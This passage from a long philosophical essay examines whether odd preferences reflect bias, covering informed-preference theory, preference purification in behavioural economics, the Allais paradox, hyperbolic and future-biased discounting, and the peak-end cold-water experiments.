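It may not always be possible to inform someone without changing them in other ways. Someone who has never felt fear might be unable to learn what a terrifying day is like without first becoming capable of fear. If they then refused a dangerous job they used to love, nobody could say whether the new information or the new capacity for fear had changed their mind.

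### Why idealise at all

In his 2005 paper "Why Idealize?", David Enoch asks why subjectivists consult an informed self. If a person's desires make things good for her, her actual desires should be enough. As Sobel recounts the argument, Enoch compares idealising to servicing a watch. It makes sense to change the battery because there is a correct time and a serviced watch is more likely to show it. If the watch *determined* the time, whatever it showed would be right, and nobody would have that reason to service it. Enoch concludes that improving a person's desires likewise makes sense only if there are already facts about what is good for her.

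Enoch considers other reasons for idealising. One is that it gives more plausible results, as with the woman and her sweetheart. He replies that many theories could be made to fit the same cases, so a theory needs more than that in its favour. Another is that people already do something like this when they try to imagine an option fully before trusting their desire for it. Enoch thinks they do so because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that value is there to be discovered. He concedes that his argument doesn't apply to subjectivists who openly propose to revise that ordinary way of thinking, and Sobel notes that many of them have been doing so.

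Sobel's main reply is that subjectivists want the person to know what she is choosing, a reason Enoch overlooked. The ice cream test shows why this reason doesn't require independent facts about value. People clean their palate between flavours so that they react to pistachio and not to toothpaste. Nobody does it believing that pistachio is the best flavour for them whether or not they like it.

Sobel seems right that this is a reason a subjectivist can accept. It explains why one should give the person an accurate picture of her options, but it doesn't support every improvement philosophers have proposed. Harsanyi's exclusion of envy, for example, needs a different justification.

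Both sides can use the informed-preference test to find factual errors, but they disagree about what to conclude when an odd preference passes. If Talia learned everything about grass and her other options and still wanted to count, a subjectivist who idealises would conclude that counting is good for her. Someone who believes in independent facts about value could say that her informed preference is some evidence of this, but she might still be wrong.

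### Purified preferences in economics

Economists face this problem in practice because they have long measured welfare by how well people satisfy their preferences. Many now respond to evidence of inconsistent choices by trying to work out what people would have chosen without their mistakes, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach assumes an implausible view of the mind.

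Some mistakes are easy to identify. Energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to find the cheapest. It seems safe to assume that they would rather pay less. In other cases nobody can identify a correct answer this way. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave coffee mugs to some students and asked what price they would sell them for, and asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could leave with either a mug or cash, but the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether the sellers valued the mug too highly or the choosers valued it too little.

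In Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example, customers in a cafeteria tend to take whichever food is most prominent. A director who wants to help them needs to know what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues introduce a customer, Joe, who takes cream cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. They imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has these powers, and ask whether the position of the cake would still affect SuperReasoner's choice.

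Infante and colleagues think it could, for the following reasons:

1. SuperReasoner knows everything the fruit would do for his health and exactly how much he would enjoy the cake.
2. To rank the two, he has to weigh health against enjoyment. Nobody has shown that facts and logic always determine a single correct weighting.
3. If they don't, he can reason perfectly and still have no overall ranking of cake and fruit.
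4. He shares Joe's feelings, so he is inclined to take whichever is at the front. Since neither option is better by his own lights, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following that inclination.

If a truly rational person must rank everything, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, perhaps arbitrarily. The director would learn very little about Joe from it, because Joe has never made up any such ranking.

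Purification therefore works only if Joe already has complete and stable preferences underneath his mistakes. Infante and colleagues call the supposed owner of these preferences the inner rational agent, and say this view treats Joe's ordinary psychology as a shell that gets in the agent's way. They object that economists assume Joe has this hidden rational capacity without any psychological theory of how it works, not that economists believe in a literal person inside his head.

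Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. Infante and colleagues doubt that the slow system is the inner agent. They say it evolved later and seems mainly to help when the fast one gets into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to have a full set of preferences of its own.

### Correcting an inconsistency without finding an error

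A puzzle about gambling, due to the economist Maurice Allais, makes the disagreement more precise. The statistician Leonard Savage described it as a lottery with a hundred tickets. A person chooses first between Gambles 1 and 2, then between Gambles 3 and 4:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
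| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because it makes them rich for certain, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize. These preferences conflict under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, in which a gamble's value is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. If *u* stands for utility and winning nothing has a utility of zero, preferring Gamble 1 means that 0.11 × *u*($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × *u*($2,500,000), and preferring Gamble 4 means that the first amount is smaller.

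Savage had both preferences at first. Then he noticed that within each pair the gambles differ only if one of the first eleven tickets comes up. He asked himself whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000, and decided that he wouldn't. He therefore switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and felt that he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues don't object to Savage changing his mind, but they doubt that he discovered what he had preferred all along. He had three mutually inconsistent inclinations and chose to trust the one he felt surest of. Someone else could reflect just as carefully and give up the preference for Gamble 1 instead.

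Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a way to make such corrections for a person who can't be consulted. They imagine a doctor whose patient is unconscious but once answered a survey about medical risks. The doctor fits a psychological model to the answers, including a term for how the patient weights probabilities. Most people give more weight to an increase in probability from 99% to 100% than to one from 10% to 11%, which helps to explain Allais's puzzle. The doctor then replaces the patient's weights with the actual probabilities and chooses the treatment that ranks highest in the corrected model.

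This treats the uneven weights as a mistake, and Infante and colleagues ask what the mistake could be. People who face Allais's gambles have just heard the probabilities and could presumably repeat them correctly. They choose *as if* they had false beliefs about the odds, but that is no evidence that they do, because they might simply care about certainty. The choices fit either explanation, much as the theorem about biases and values predicts. If a patient really does care about certainty, a doctor who corrects the patient's weights replaces one of the patient's values.

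### Hausman's reply and Joe in front of the mirror

Hausman agrees that there are no inner rational agents but denies that purification needs them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) set out his reply and answer it in *‘On the Econ within’*. Hausman supposes that Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman argues that these ordinary facts are enough to tell us that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets, and so that he would prefer the fruit if he were thinking straight.

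Infante and colleagues respond by adding detail to the story. Joe cares about his health, but he also believes that small pleasures matter and that a person can be too bound by past resolutions. He thinks about the cake when he is in the cafeteria, and about his waistline when he is in front of the mirror, where he regrets eating it. If he had brought only enough money for the fruit, he would regret that too when he got to the cafeteria. Hausman takes Joe's view at the mirror to be that of the real Joe, but Infante and colleagues see no reason why his view in the cafeteria shouldn't be. Asking Joe which setting is more representative of his true self won't settle the question, because his answer may depend on where he is when we ask.

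They make a similar point about Hausman's proposal to measure preferences in settings "without bias". When experimenters ask people to choose between two options and then ask how much money each is worth to them, some people choose one but put a higher price on the other, and it isn't obvious which question is the biased one.

Hausman is surely right about some people like Joe. If Joe regretted the cake in every setting except the thirty seconds at the counter, and never regretted missing it, there would be a strong case that choosing it was a mistake. But Infante and colleagues show that regret in one setting isn't enough to establish a mistake. An observer should also find out whether the person would have regretted the opposite choice.

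### Purification without an inner agent

The inner agent seems necessary if a purified preference has to be the output of some hidden process of correct reasoning. Structural rationality avoids this requirement because it doesn't depend on how a person's attitudes arose. On this account, Joe's purified preferences are those of an imaginary Joe whose attitudes are consistent but otherwise as close as possible to the real Joe's, even if nothing inside the real Joe produced them.

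Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing the fruit, and knows that the choice is up to him, but intends to take the cake. These attitudes conflict. Replacing his intention to take the cake with an intention to take the fruit removes the conflict and gives Hausman's answer.

Unfortunately, Joe can also resolve the conflict with a single change by giving up his intention to stay healthy, which leaves him free to eat the cake. Often one of the two changes will conflict more with his other plans, as giving up on health would if he also had a gym membership and a half-finished diet plan. When neither does, a defender of this account can choose between them using general knowledge about what is good for people. Health usually is, so Joe should keep his intention to stay healthy.

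Using a tie-breaker is legitimate only if preferences are evidence of what is good for a person. If welfare consists in satisfying preferences, there is no further fact about a person's good for the general knowledge to cover. Hausman accepts the evidential view. He thinks that satisfying preferences, even informed and consistent ones, isn't what makes a life go well, but that such preferences are usually a good guide to what does.

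The tie-breaker also puts people with unusual values at risk. If Joe consistently preferred cake to health, defenders of this account could let his preference outweigh the general rule, but almost everyone is inconsistent about something. When someone with unusual values has a conflict that could be repaired in two equally small ways, the tie-breaker will favour the repair that makes them more like other people. For example, a devoted grass-counter who sometimes forgets her running total could lose her hobby.

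### Fumagalli's defence of informed preferences

Fumagalli defends a stronger claim than Hausman's, that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of her informed preferences. He requires preferences to be based on accurate information and reasonably consistent, and he replies to Infante and colleagues that these conditions do not concern how the preferences were formed. Economists can check whether a preference meets them without assuming that the person has a complete set of underlying preferences.

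His model is the approach of the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They count one option as better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choice varies with irrelevant features of the situation, economists should treat the matter as undecided unless they can show that some of the choices were mistakes. Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with the information available to them, and would have chosen differently without the misunderstanding. He calls this a characterisation failure. It describes the easy case of the woman who is wrong about coffee in a form that experimenters can look for.

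Under a definition like this, a preference isn't mistaken just because it is unusual. A person who accepts the torture trade makes no characterisation failure if they know what the torture and the years would be like, however strange their choice looks. An economist who follows Bernheim doesn't need to assume anything about how a normal person would weigh the two.

One of Fumagalli's reasons for thinking that his conditions track welfare is harder to accept. He argues that people tend to do better by satisfying informed and consistent preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, might pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, minus the money. But a person can avoid such losses without having consistent underlying preferences. Infante and colleagues describe someone who never swaps anything. She can't lose money through a cycle of trades,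 but what she ends up with depends entirely on what she started with.

Fumagalli has better evidence from experiments in which people revised their intransitive choices after noticing them. This suggests that many people want their preferences to be transitive, so correcting intransitive ones serves their own aims. The experiments give less support for correcting the uneven weights in Allais's puzzle, which many people are happy to keep.

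### If there is no settled preference underneath

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* gives a general reason to doubt that people's true preferences can be recovered. Purification requires assuming that a person's true preferences don't depend on context, which is hard to justify when everything the person does depends on context. There may therefore be no method that works in every case. Bernheim himself thinks that people often combine the many aspects of their experience into a judgment only when they have to choose.

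If this is right, observers can still follow Sugden and respect people's choices. Infante and colleagues also suggest that a professional who needs a consistent model could go on building one, provided nobody mistakes it for a discovery. For example, an economist mapping unemployment has to assign one address to a person with two homes, but needn't claim it is their real one. Similarly, a doctor could make a patient's survey answers consistent in order to choose a treatment, without claiming to have found the patient's hidden preferences.

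Fumagalli's approach allows a third response, reporting a range. Suppose someone would pay $3 for a mug in one setting and $7 in another, without misunderstanding anything in either. We can say that they would be better off buying it for $2 and worse off buying it for $8. Between $3 and $7, their preferences don't determine whether buying it would make them better off.

Ord's preference might have the same structure. Perhaps he would always accept a day of torture for fifty happy years and always refuse it for an extra week, whatever the setting and however much information he had. For ten years, he might accept after a good holiday and refuse after reading a survivor's memoir, even if he fully understood the options both times. His willingness to make the fifty-year trade would then be a settled preference that an observer could respect or dispute. His answer at ten years wouldn't be an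 error, but it wouldn't be a considered preference either, and more facts wouldn't make it one.

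## Discounting the future

Someone can know exactly what an experience will be like and still care less about it because it is years away. Tomasik lists this among the biases that might explain preferences he finds hard to believe. It could explain Ord's preference only if the ten happy years came before the torture. If the torture came tomorrow and the happy years came at the end of his life, caring less about later events would make the trade look worse to him.

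### Reasons to want something sooner

Near bias is caring less about a good or bad experience *only* because it lies further in the future. Suppose a woman would rather eat her favourite dessert today than tomorrow. *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* (Latham, Miller and colleagues, 2024) points out that she may be hungrier today than she expects to be tomorrow, or she may worry that the dessert will go off. In either case, she is only apparently near-biased, because the date doesn't matter to her for its own sake.

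A person may also discount the future because she expects to change. If someone offers this woman a ticket to a concert in thirty years, she may value it less because she doubts she will still like the band. We could check by asking how much she would value a ticket for next week if she expected her taste to change by then. If she would value it just as little, the delay itself is not her reason for discounting the later concert.

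Even well-known examples of near bias may not actually show it. In the Stanford marshmallow experiment, children could eat one marshmallow now or wait fifteen minutes and get two. Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, notes that many of the children who didn't wait came from poorer homes and seem to have doubted that the second marshmallow would arrive. A child who doubts this may be right to eat the first one.

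The philosopher Craig Callender suspects that nobody could ever separate an event's date from everything that comes with it, such as ageing and fading memories. If he is right, it may make little sense to ask whether people care about the date alone. We can still rule out the ordinary explanations for a preference before blaming near bias.

### Steady and hyperbolic discounting

Suppose the woman can have a 60-minute massage now or a 100-minute massage in ten days, and she enjoys every minute equally. Economists would describe her impatience with a formula for the present value *V* of an amount *A* that arrives after *D* days.

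If she discounts the future at a steady rate, the formula is exponential: *V* = *A* × δ<sup>*D*</sup>, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.94, each extra day of waiting removes 6% of whatever value is left. The hyperbolic formula, which Evans and colleagues used for the walkers tempted by doughnuts, is *V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*). Here are the values with *k* = 0.1, first for the original offer and then with thirty days added to both dates:

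| | 60 minutes now | 100 minutes in 10 days | 60 minutes in 30 days | 100 minutes in 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, *k* = 0.1 | 60 | 50 | 15 | 20 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.94 | 60 | 53.9 | 9.4 | 8.4 |

Under either formula, she takes the short massage if she can have it now. When both massages are at least a month away, she still prefers the short one if she discounts exponentially, but prefers the long one if she discounts hyperbolically.

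For the exponential discounter, adding thirty days to both waits multiplies the value of each massage by about 0.16, so the preference between them can never reverse. For the hyperbolic discounter, the same delay multiplies the value of the short massage by 0.25 and the value of the long one by 0.4, so the preference can reverse.

### When a reversal shows a mistake

If the hyperbolic discounter chooses a month ahead, she plans to wait for the long massage. On day thirty, she is again comparing 60 with 50, and she takes the short one, though she has learned nothing new. She could also lose money this way, by paying a little today to swap the short massage for the long one and paying again on day thirty to swap back. Latham and colleagues say that economists object to hyperbolic discounting for this reason, not because it is arbitrary.

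The reversal shows that two of her rankings conflict, but not which is the mistake. The same is true of Joe, who wanted cake in the cafeteria and regretted it at the mirror. We need to know which ranking she stands by. If she asked the spa in advance not to let her switch, and says afterwards that she gave in, that is good evidence that her choice on day thirty was an error by her own standards. If she decides on day thirty that waiting was a silly plan, and still thinks so weeks later, she may just have changed her mind.

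Later regret doesn't by itself show that a preference was biased. By day fifty, both massages would be in the past, and even a steady discounter might wish she had chosen the longer one. But she preferred the short massage at every moment before she took it, so she never went against a plan to wait. An observer who thinks she should have waited has to argue that caring less about later pleasures is itself a mistake.

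### Whether the hyperbolic pattern is a preference

*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) argues that hyperbolic discounting in choices about money comes largely from the difficulty of the task, whereas most explanations appeal to what people want or what tempts them. It is hard to work out what $50 in a year is worth to you now. If people guess roughly, and their guesses vary too little with the length of the delay, they will look very impatient over a month and fairly patient over seven years, even if they really discount the future at a steady rate.

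To test this, Enke and colleagues gave 500 people a task with the delay taken out. In the ordinary version, participants said how much money now would be worth as much to them as a payment of $40 to $52 after a delay of up to seven years. In the other version, which the researchers call an atemporal mirror, participants valued an immediate payment that "shrank" by 4% once for each month of delay in the original. So "$50 in 12 months" became "$50 shrunk 12 times", which is about $30.60. Nobody had to wait for this money, so being impatient was no reason to value it at anything other than $30.60.

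People still made hyperbolic mistakes, valuing the payments too low after a few shrinkings and too high after many. Enke and colleagues converted all the answers into yearly discount rates. With real delays, the rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. In the mirrors, it fell by 4.8 points for each extra twelve shrinkings, or 86% as much.

Two similar patterns can have different causes, but the same people tended to give similar answers in both tasks, which is some evidence of a shared cause. The correlation of 0.34 is high for this field but leaves most of the variation in people's answers about delays unexplained.

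Enke and colleagues looked for signs of guessing in two other ways:

- They asked 645 people how sure they were that each answer reflected what the money was worth to them, and repeated some of the questions. When people were fully sure and gave consistent answers, their discount rates fell with delay only about a tenth as much as in the remaining decisions. Another 500 people, who chose between real food-delivery vouchers, showed a similar link between doubt and hyperbolic choices.
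- They gave 302 people the amounts or dates as arithmetic problems, so that $40 became "(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12", with 25 seconds to answer. Average uncertainty rose from 21.7% to 35.2%, and the answers became more hyperbolic.

In an earlier paper, Enke and Graeber (2021) found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. This makes sense if their first answers were just guesses.

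But the complexity account doesn't explain reversals. When Enke and colleagues delayed both payments by four or six months without changing the gap between them, people became slightly more patient, by about 4 percentage points a year. In the mirrors the corresponding change went the other way, and the effect was no stronger in uncertain people. So there may be a real pull towards immediate rewards, but it is much smaller than the hyperbolic pattern suggests.

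These results are about money, and most of the delayed payments were hypothetical. They don't measure how people weigh a massage or a day of torture. But they show that an observer can't infer a struggle with temptation just because someone's discount rate falls with delay, since the person may instead find compound percentages difficult.

### Is near bias arbitrary?

A steady discounter may have made no calculation error and broken no plan. The main philosophical objection to her near bias is that she gives weight to something that doesn't matter. *Do time-biases promote or frustrate wellbeing?* quotes Henry Sidgwick, who held that nobody should choose a lesser good now over a greater one later unless the later one is less certain. The argument runs roughly as follows:

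1. The date of an experience makes no difference in itself to how good or bad the experience is.
2. If something makes no difference to how good or bad an experience is, it is arbitrary to care less about the experience because of it.
3. Arbitrary preferences are irrational.
4. Therefore near bias is irrational.

The first premise is hard to deny. A toothache next year will hurt as much as the same toothache tomorrow, and a near-biased person can agree.

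She is more likely to reject the second premise. She claims only that she minds the later toothache less now, not that it is less painful. People are often partial in this way. Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, observes that each of us cares more about our own career than about a stranger's, and we don't usually conclude that ours is objectively more important. Perhaps people can be partial to the present in the same way that they are partial to themselves.

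Defenders of the argument reply with Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. His indifference seems plainly arbitrary, and they think "it's further away" is no better a reason to care less about pain than "it's on a Tuesday".

The third premise depends on what "rational" means. For a Humean, caring more about this week than next year could be a basic preference, like a taste for mint ice cream, and need no justification. Phillips notes that economists and psychologists are more likely than philosophers to think that rationality requires only consistency, in which case a steady near bias counts as rational. The argument works only if rationality can require people to care about their own future suffering, whatever they want. Many people find that plausible, but someone who is near-biased might not.

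Another objection to near bias is that it makes people worse off. Steep discounting tends to go with smoking, heavy drinking and poor saving. But *Do time-biases promote or frustrate wellbeing?* measured time biases and wellbeing directly and found no evidence that near-biased people were doing worse. The participants judged their lives from the present, though, so someone whose choices hadn't harmed her yet might still have reported doing well.

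### Present concerns and future selves

Phillips mentions a view that acting rationally means satisfying one's present desires. Suppose a woman of 25 spends everything she earns. She knows she will be poor at 70, and she doesn't much mind. At 70 she will mind a great deal, but on this view that gives her no reason to save unless she cares about it now.

She might add that there is no neutral point of view from which to correct her. *Do time-biases promote or frustrate wellbeing?* raises the possibility that a time-biased person has one ranking of her possible lives at 25 and another at 70, and no ranking that is independent of her age. If so, someone who tells her at 25 that her life as a whole would go better if she saved is only reporting how she will rank her possible lives later.

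Tomasik replies that the preferences of future selves also count. The woman's wish at 70 to heat her flat will be as real as her wish at 25 for a holiday. A preference utilitarian can hardly disagree, since it would be strange to count strangers' preferences but not those she will have at 70.

This gives other people a reason to encourage her to save, but it doesn't show that her preference for the holiday is biased. They might also want her to save for her daughter's sake, but the daughter's needs wouldn't prove that the mother was wrong about what she herself wanted. So an observer can accept the woman's preference as considered and still think her future preferences outweigh it.

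The present-desire view also has trouble with the hyperbolic discounter. It implies that she is right both to plan to wait and to abandon that plan on day thirty. Most people who have broken a resolution would say that at least one of those choices was a mistake.

### Future bias

Parfit imagined waking up in a hospital, unable to remember whether he had already had his operation. Surgeons there operate without anaesthetic because the patient has to cooperate, and afterwards they give the patient a drug that removes all memory of the operation. The nurse knows that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. While she goes to check which, he hopes that he had the ten-hour operation yesterday.

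Most people share this hope, although the life they hope for contains nine more hours of agony. It is an example of future bias, which is caring less about a good or bad experience only because it is past. Many philosophers think future bias is permissible, and some think there would be something wrong with a patient who lacked it.

We care less about past pain than future pain, which is awkward for anyone who thinks near bias is arbitrary. If the date of a pain makes no difference to how bad it is, yesterday's pain should matter as much as today's. Phillips, following Parfit, points out that we can't explain the difference by saying that the past is beyond our control, because the future may be too. If you were certain to be tortured this afternoon, you would still care about it more than if it were already over.

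David Brink suspects that dread explains much of the appeal of future bias. A patient with an operation ahead of him has to anticipate the pain, which is unpleasant. When Brink sets this dread aside, the preference seems less obviously right to him. He also objects that future bias is unstable, because a week earlier, with both operations still ahead, the same patient would have hoped for the one-hour operation.

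So future bias also leads to a reversal when nothing has changed except the time. But in this case, most people would stand by their relief on hearing that the ten hours were over, rather than look back on it as a moment of weakness.

### Does future bias lead to worse outcomes?

Dougherty argued in 2011 that future bias can harm people who are also strongly risk-averse, meaning willing to give something up to make the worst outcome less bad. The bias might otherwise seem harmless, since nobody can choose to have had more pain yesterday. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* describes his example. A patient will have either four hours of surgery on Monday and one on Thursday, or three hours on Thursday only. The two schedules are equally likely. She can take one pill before Monday and another on Wednesday, when temporary amnesia keeps her from knowing whether she had surgery on Monday.

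| Minutes of pain on Thursday | If she also has surgery on Monday | If she has surgery only on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| No pills | 60 | 180 |
| Early pill | 31 | 211 |
| Both pills | 61 | 181 |

Before Monday, her worst possible total is 300 minutes of pain. The early pill cuts that to 271 and adds only one minute to her pain on average, so she takes it. On Wednesday she no longer cares about any pain she had on Monday, and the worst she can now face is 211 minutes on Thursday. The late pill cuts that to 181, so she takes it as well. Whichever schedule she is on, the two pills together have given her an extra minute of pain for no benefit. A patient who still counted Monday's pain would have refused the late pill, because it raises the worst total from 271 minutes to 301.

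Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan combine future bias with a wish to avoid regret. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* illustrates their argument with two dogs, Annie and Freddie, who have to take turns with a bone. If Freddie goes first, then when he finishes he will wish he hadn't, because his pleasure will be over while Annie's is still to come. He won't have this regret if he goes second, so he would accept a slightly smaller bone to do so.

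Both arguments show that a combination of preferences can be harmful. Dougherty, Greene and Sullivan blame future bias. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* questions this step, because preferences that are harmless separately can cause trouble together, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Dougherty could reply that we can see why those three preferences conflict, whereas it is hard to see why future bias would conflict with risk aversion unless one of them were already irrational. But our failure to see the reason isn't much evidence against either one, and it gives us no grounds for blaming future bias rather than risk aversion.

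In the same paper's study, philosophy students faced Dougherty's choices. Of the 75 who passed the comprehension checks, 19 (25.3%) took both pills. The paper concludes that about a quarter of the people tested could be "pain pumped". This is weak evidence, because about a quarter would also have taken both pills if every student had decided on each pill by tossing a coin. Taking one pill had no detectable connection with taking the other.

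In his 2015 paper, Dougherty gives more everyday examples. In one, Victoria gives past pleasure and pain a fifth of the weight she gives future pleasure and pain. She has a free hour and can either sunbathe, which is worth 10 to her, or garden, which causes discomfort worth -10 but gives her a tidy lawn worth 15. She sunbathes, because gardening has a net value of only 5. An hour later, the pleasure of sunbathing counts for only 2. The discomfort of gardening would also have shrunk to 2, but the lawn would still be worth 15, so gardening would now have a net value of 13, and she regrets her choice.

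She also volunteers to clear rubbish from a riverbank and decides that five unpleasant hours would be her fair share. Once she has worked the five hours, they seem no worse to her than one hour still to come, so by her own reckoning she hasn't done enough.

Dougherty thinks these changes of mind are irrational but admits that many readers disagree. The riverbank case is the more convincing of the two, because Victoria lets her relief that the work is over change her estimate of how much she has done. But someone could be just as relieved and still count five hours of work as five hours. According to *Future bias in action*, Antti Kauppinen holds a view of this kind, that future bias is permissible as long as it doesn't influence a person's choices or contradict an earlier preference they have already acted on.

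### Whether future bias can be assessed at all

Phillips argues that future bias is neither rational nor irrational. Suppose a magician offers you either a wonderful holiday in your past or a merely pleasant one in your future. Phillips says your preference can be assessed only if you can picture both options with everything that matters to the choice. You can tell how enjoyable the past holiday was only by imagining it from the inside, as if it were happening now. But your preference is future-biased only if it depends on the holiday being over. You would therefore have to picture the same holiday as both present and past, which nobody can coherently do.

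The magician is offering a past holiday, which you could have enjoyed immensely and then completely forgotten. Phillips therefore calls it a mistake to compare the future holiday with a pleasant memory.

If Phillips is right, philosophers can condemn near bias without having to explain why future bias is acceptable. But the argument seems to work only if a single act of imagination has to capture everything relevant to a preference. Someone choosing a wine can imagine its taste and then consider its price separately. In the same way, you could imagine the holiday as present to judge how good it was, and then take into account that it is over.

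### Experiments on arbitrariness

Critics of future bias have also looked for evidence that it is arbitrary in practice. If the bias depends on something that obviously doesn't matter, it is probably a quirk of the mind rather than a response to reasons. Brink suggested that people are future-biased about their own pain, but not about the pain of distant strangers or about things like disgrace.

The experimental results are mixed. Caruso, Gilbert and Wilson found future bias only when people thought about themselves, whereas Greene and colleagues found it for other people's pleasures and pains too. Accounts of what Greene and colleagues found for events that people don't directly experience also differ. *Future bias in action* reports that they found no future-biased majority for these events, but Latham and colleagues cite the same work as finding no difference between these events and pleasures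 or pains.

Latham and colleagues looked for an irrelevant factor that might affect both near bias and future bias. They asked participants to imagine having taken a pill that prevents a fatal disease but causes three days of intense pain sometime in the following year. In other versions, the side effect was pleasure, happiness, depression, or an extremely pleasant or unpleasant taste, smell, sight or feeling on the skin. Participants imagined waking up unsure whether the side effect had already happened. They said whether they would rather have it tomorrow or in five months, and whether they would rather have had it three days ago or have it tomorrow.

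Latham and colleagues excluded more than half the participants, mostly for failing attention and comprehension checks, which left 241 people in one experiment and 503 in another. The kind of experience made no significant difference to either bias, but whether it was good or bad did matter. People tended to want pleasant side effects sooner, as near bias predicts, but many also wanted unpleasant ones sooner, which is the opposite of what it predicts. In the first experiment, people were more future-biased about bad experiences than good ones, but there was no significant difference in the second.

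Latham and colleagues find it intuitive that a time bias shouldn't depend on whether an experience is good or bad, but they also suggest a reason the results may not be arbitrary. Waiting five months for three days of pain could mean five months of dread, which is a good reason to get the pain over with. Waiting for a pleasure can be enjoyable, or it can make the present seem dull by comparison. If participants had these feelings in mind, many may have been responding to more than the date.

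*Future bias in action* reports an experiment on whether people care less about the past because they can't change it. Participants imagined that aliens had given them about 10,000 painful electric shocks and were now offering one more. If they refused it, the aliens would travel back in time and give them extra shocks in the past. In one version, refusing added one past shock, so the total was the same either way. In another, it added 100, so refusing meant 99 more shocks in total than accepting. Other participants made no choice and only said which series of shocks they would hope to have received.

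Among the 743 people included in the analysis, future bias was weaker when they could affect the past, and also when the past option involved more shocks overall. This is some evidence that the bias responds to reasons, because a fixed aversion to future pain should not depend on whether the past can be changed. A good deal of future bias remained, perhaps because it is hard to take time travel seriously. The participants also judged their future-biased choices to be better, so an observer who called those choices mistakes couldn't cite the participants' own judgment as support.

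## Preferences that go against what the person feels

Tomasik's list of biases includes cases in which other parts of the brain override the ones that register pleasure and pain. From the outside, an observer only sees someone choosing what feels bad or refusing what feels good. This can happen in several ways:

- A patient agrees to repeat a painful procedure because she remembers it as milder than it was.
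- An addict craves a drug that he no longer enjoys.
- A monk fasts for his calling, knowing how hungry he will get.

The patient is mistaken about her own feelings, and correcting the mistake might change her mind. The addict and the monk may know how they feel, so we need some other way to decide whether either one's preference is biased.

### Choosing the longer pain

People often decide whether to repeat an experience by remembering how it went. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether this can lead them to choose more pain over less. Thirty-two male students each went through two trials, in varying order:

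- In the short trial, the student held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds.
- In the long trial, he held the other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds and then kept it there for another 30 seconds. During that time the experimenters warmed the water by about one degree without telling him. It was still unpleasant, but for most students distinctly less so.

The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one plus another half minute of pain, but 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose to repeat it. In a second experiment, 24 of 37 people did the same.

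During the trials in the first experiment, the students turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end of the long trial, 17 chose to repeat it. The other 11 students, who had felt little or no relief, split almost evenly on whether to repeat it. This fits the peak-end rule, according to which people judge a past experience mostly by its worst and last moments and largely ignore how long it lasted.

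Kahneman and colleagues call the preference for the long trial a mistake. None of the students mentioned an advantage that would have made the extra pain worthwhile. The researchers also doubt that anyone would have kept his hand in the slowly warming water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. They didn't test this, but they are probably right.

The kind of mistake is less clear. Most of the students said afterwards that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which was false. That resembles the characterisation failures Bernheim looks for, in which someone misunderstands the options. But 17 of the 32 correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer, and the students' answers about length had little to do with their choices. One muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". These students had the information they needed and didn't use it, so telling them how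 long each trial lasted might not have helped.

### Is a better memory worth some pain?

A defender of the students could say that a bad memory is itself unpleasant and may last for years, so half a minute of cool water might be worth enduring for a better one. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the students simply chose the trial they remembered as less bad, rather than making this trade.

Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*, asked people about a trade of this kind. Participants imagined needing radiation treatment that would cause either one hour of intense pain, which they would remember, or ten hours, which they would permanently forget. When they imagined that the treatment was still to come, only 19 of 163 people preferred the ten forgotten hours. When they imagined that it was over and they were waiting to hear which treatment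 they had received, 33 of 81 hoped for the ten hours.

Few people, then, seem willing in advance to suffer much more to avoid a bad memory. But ten times as much pain is a lot, and some who refused it might have accepted half a minute of cool water.

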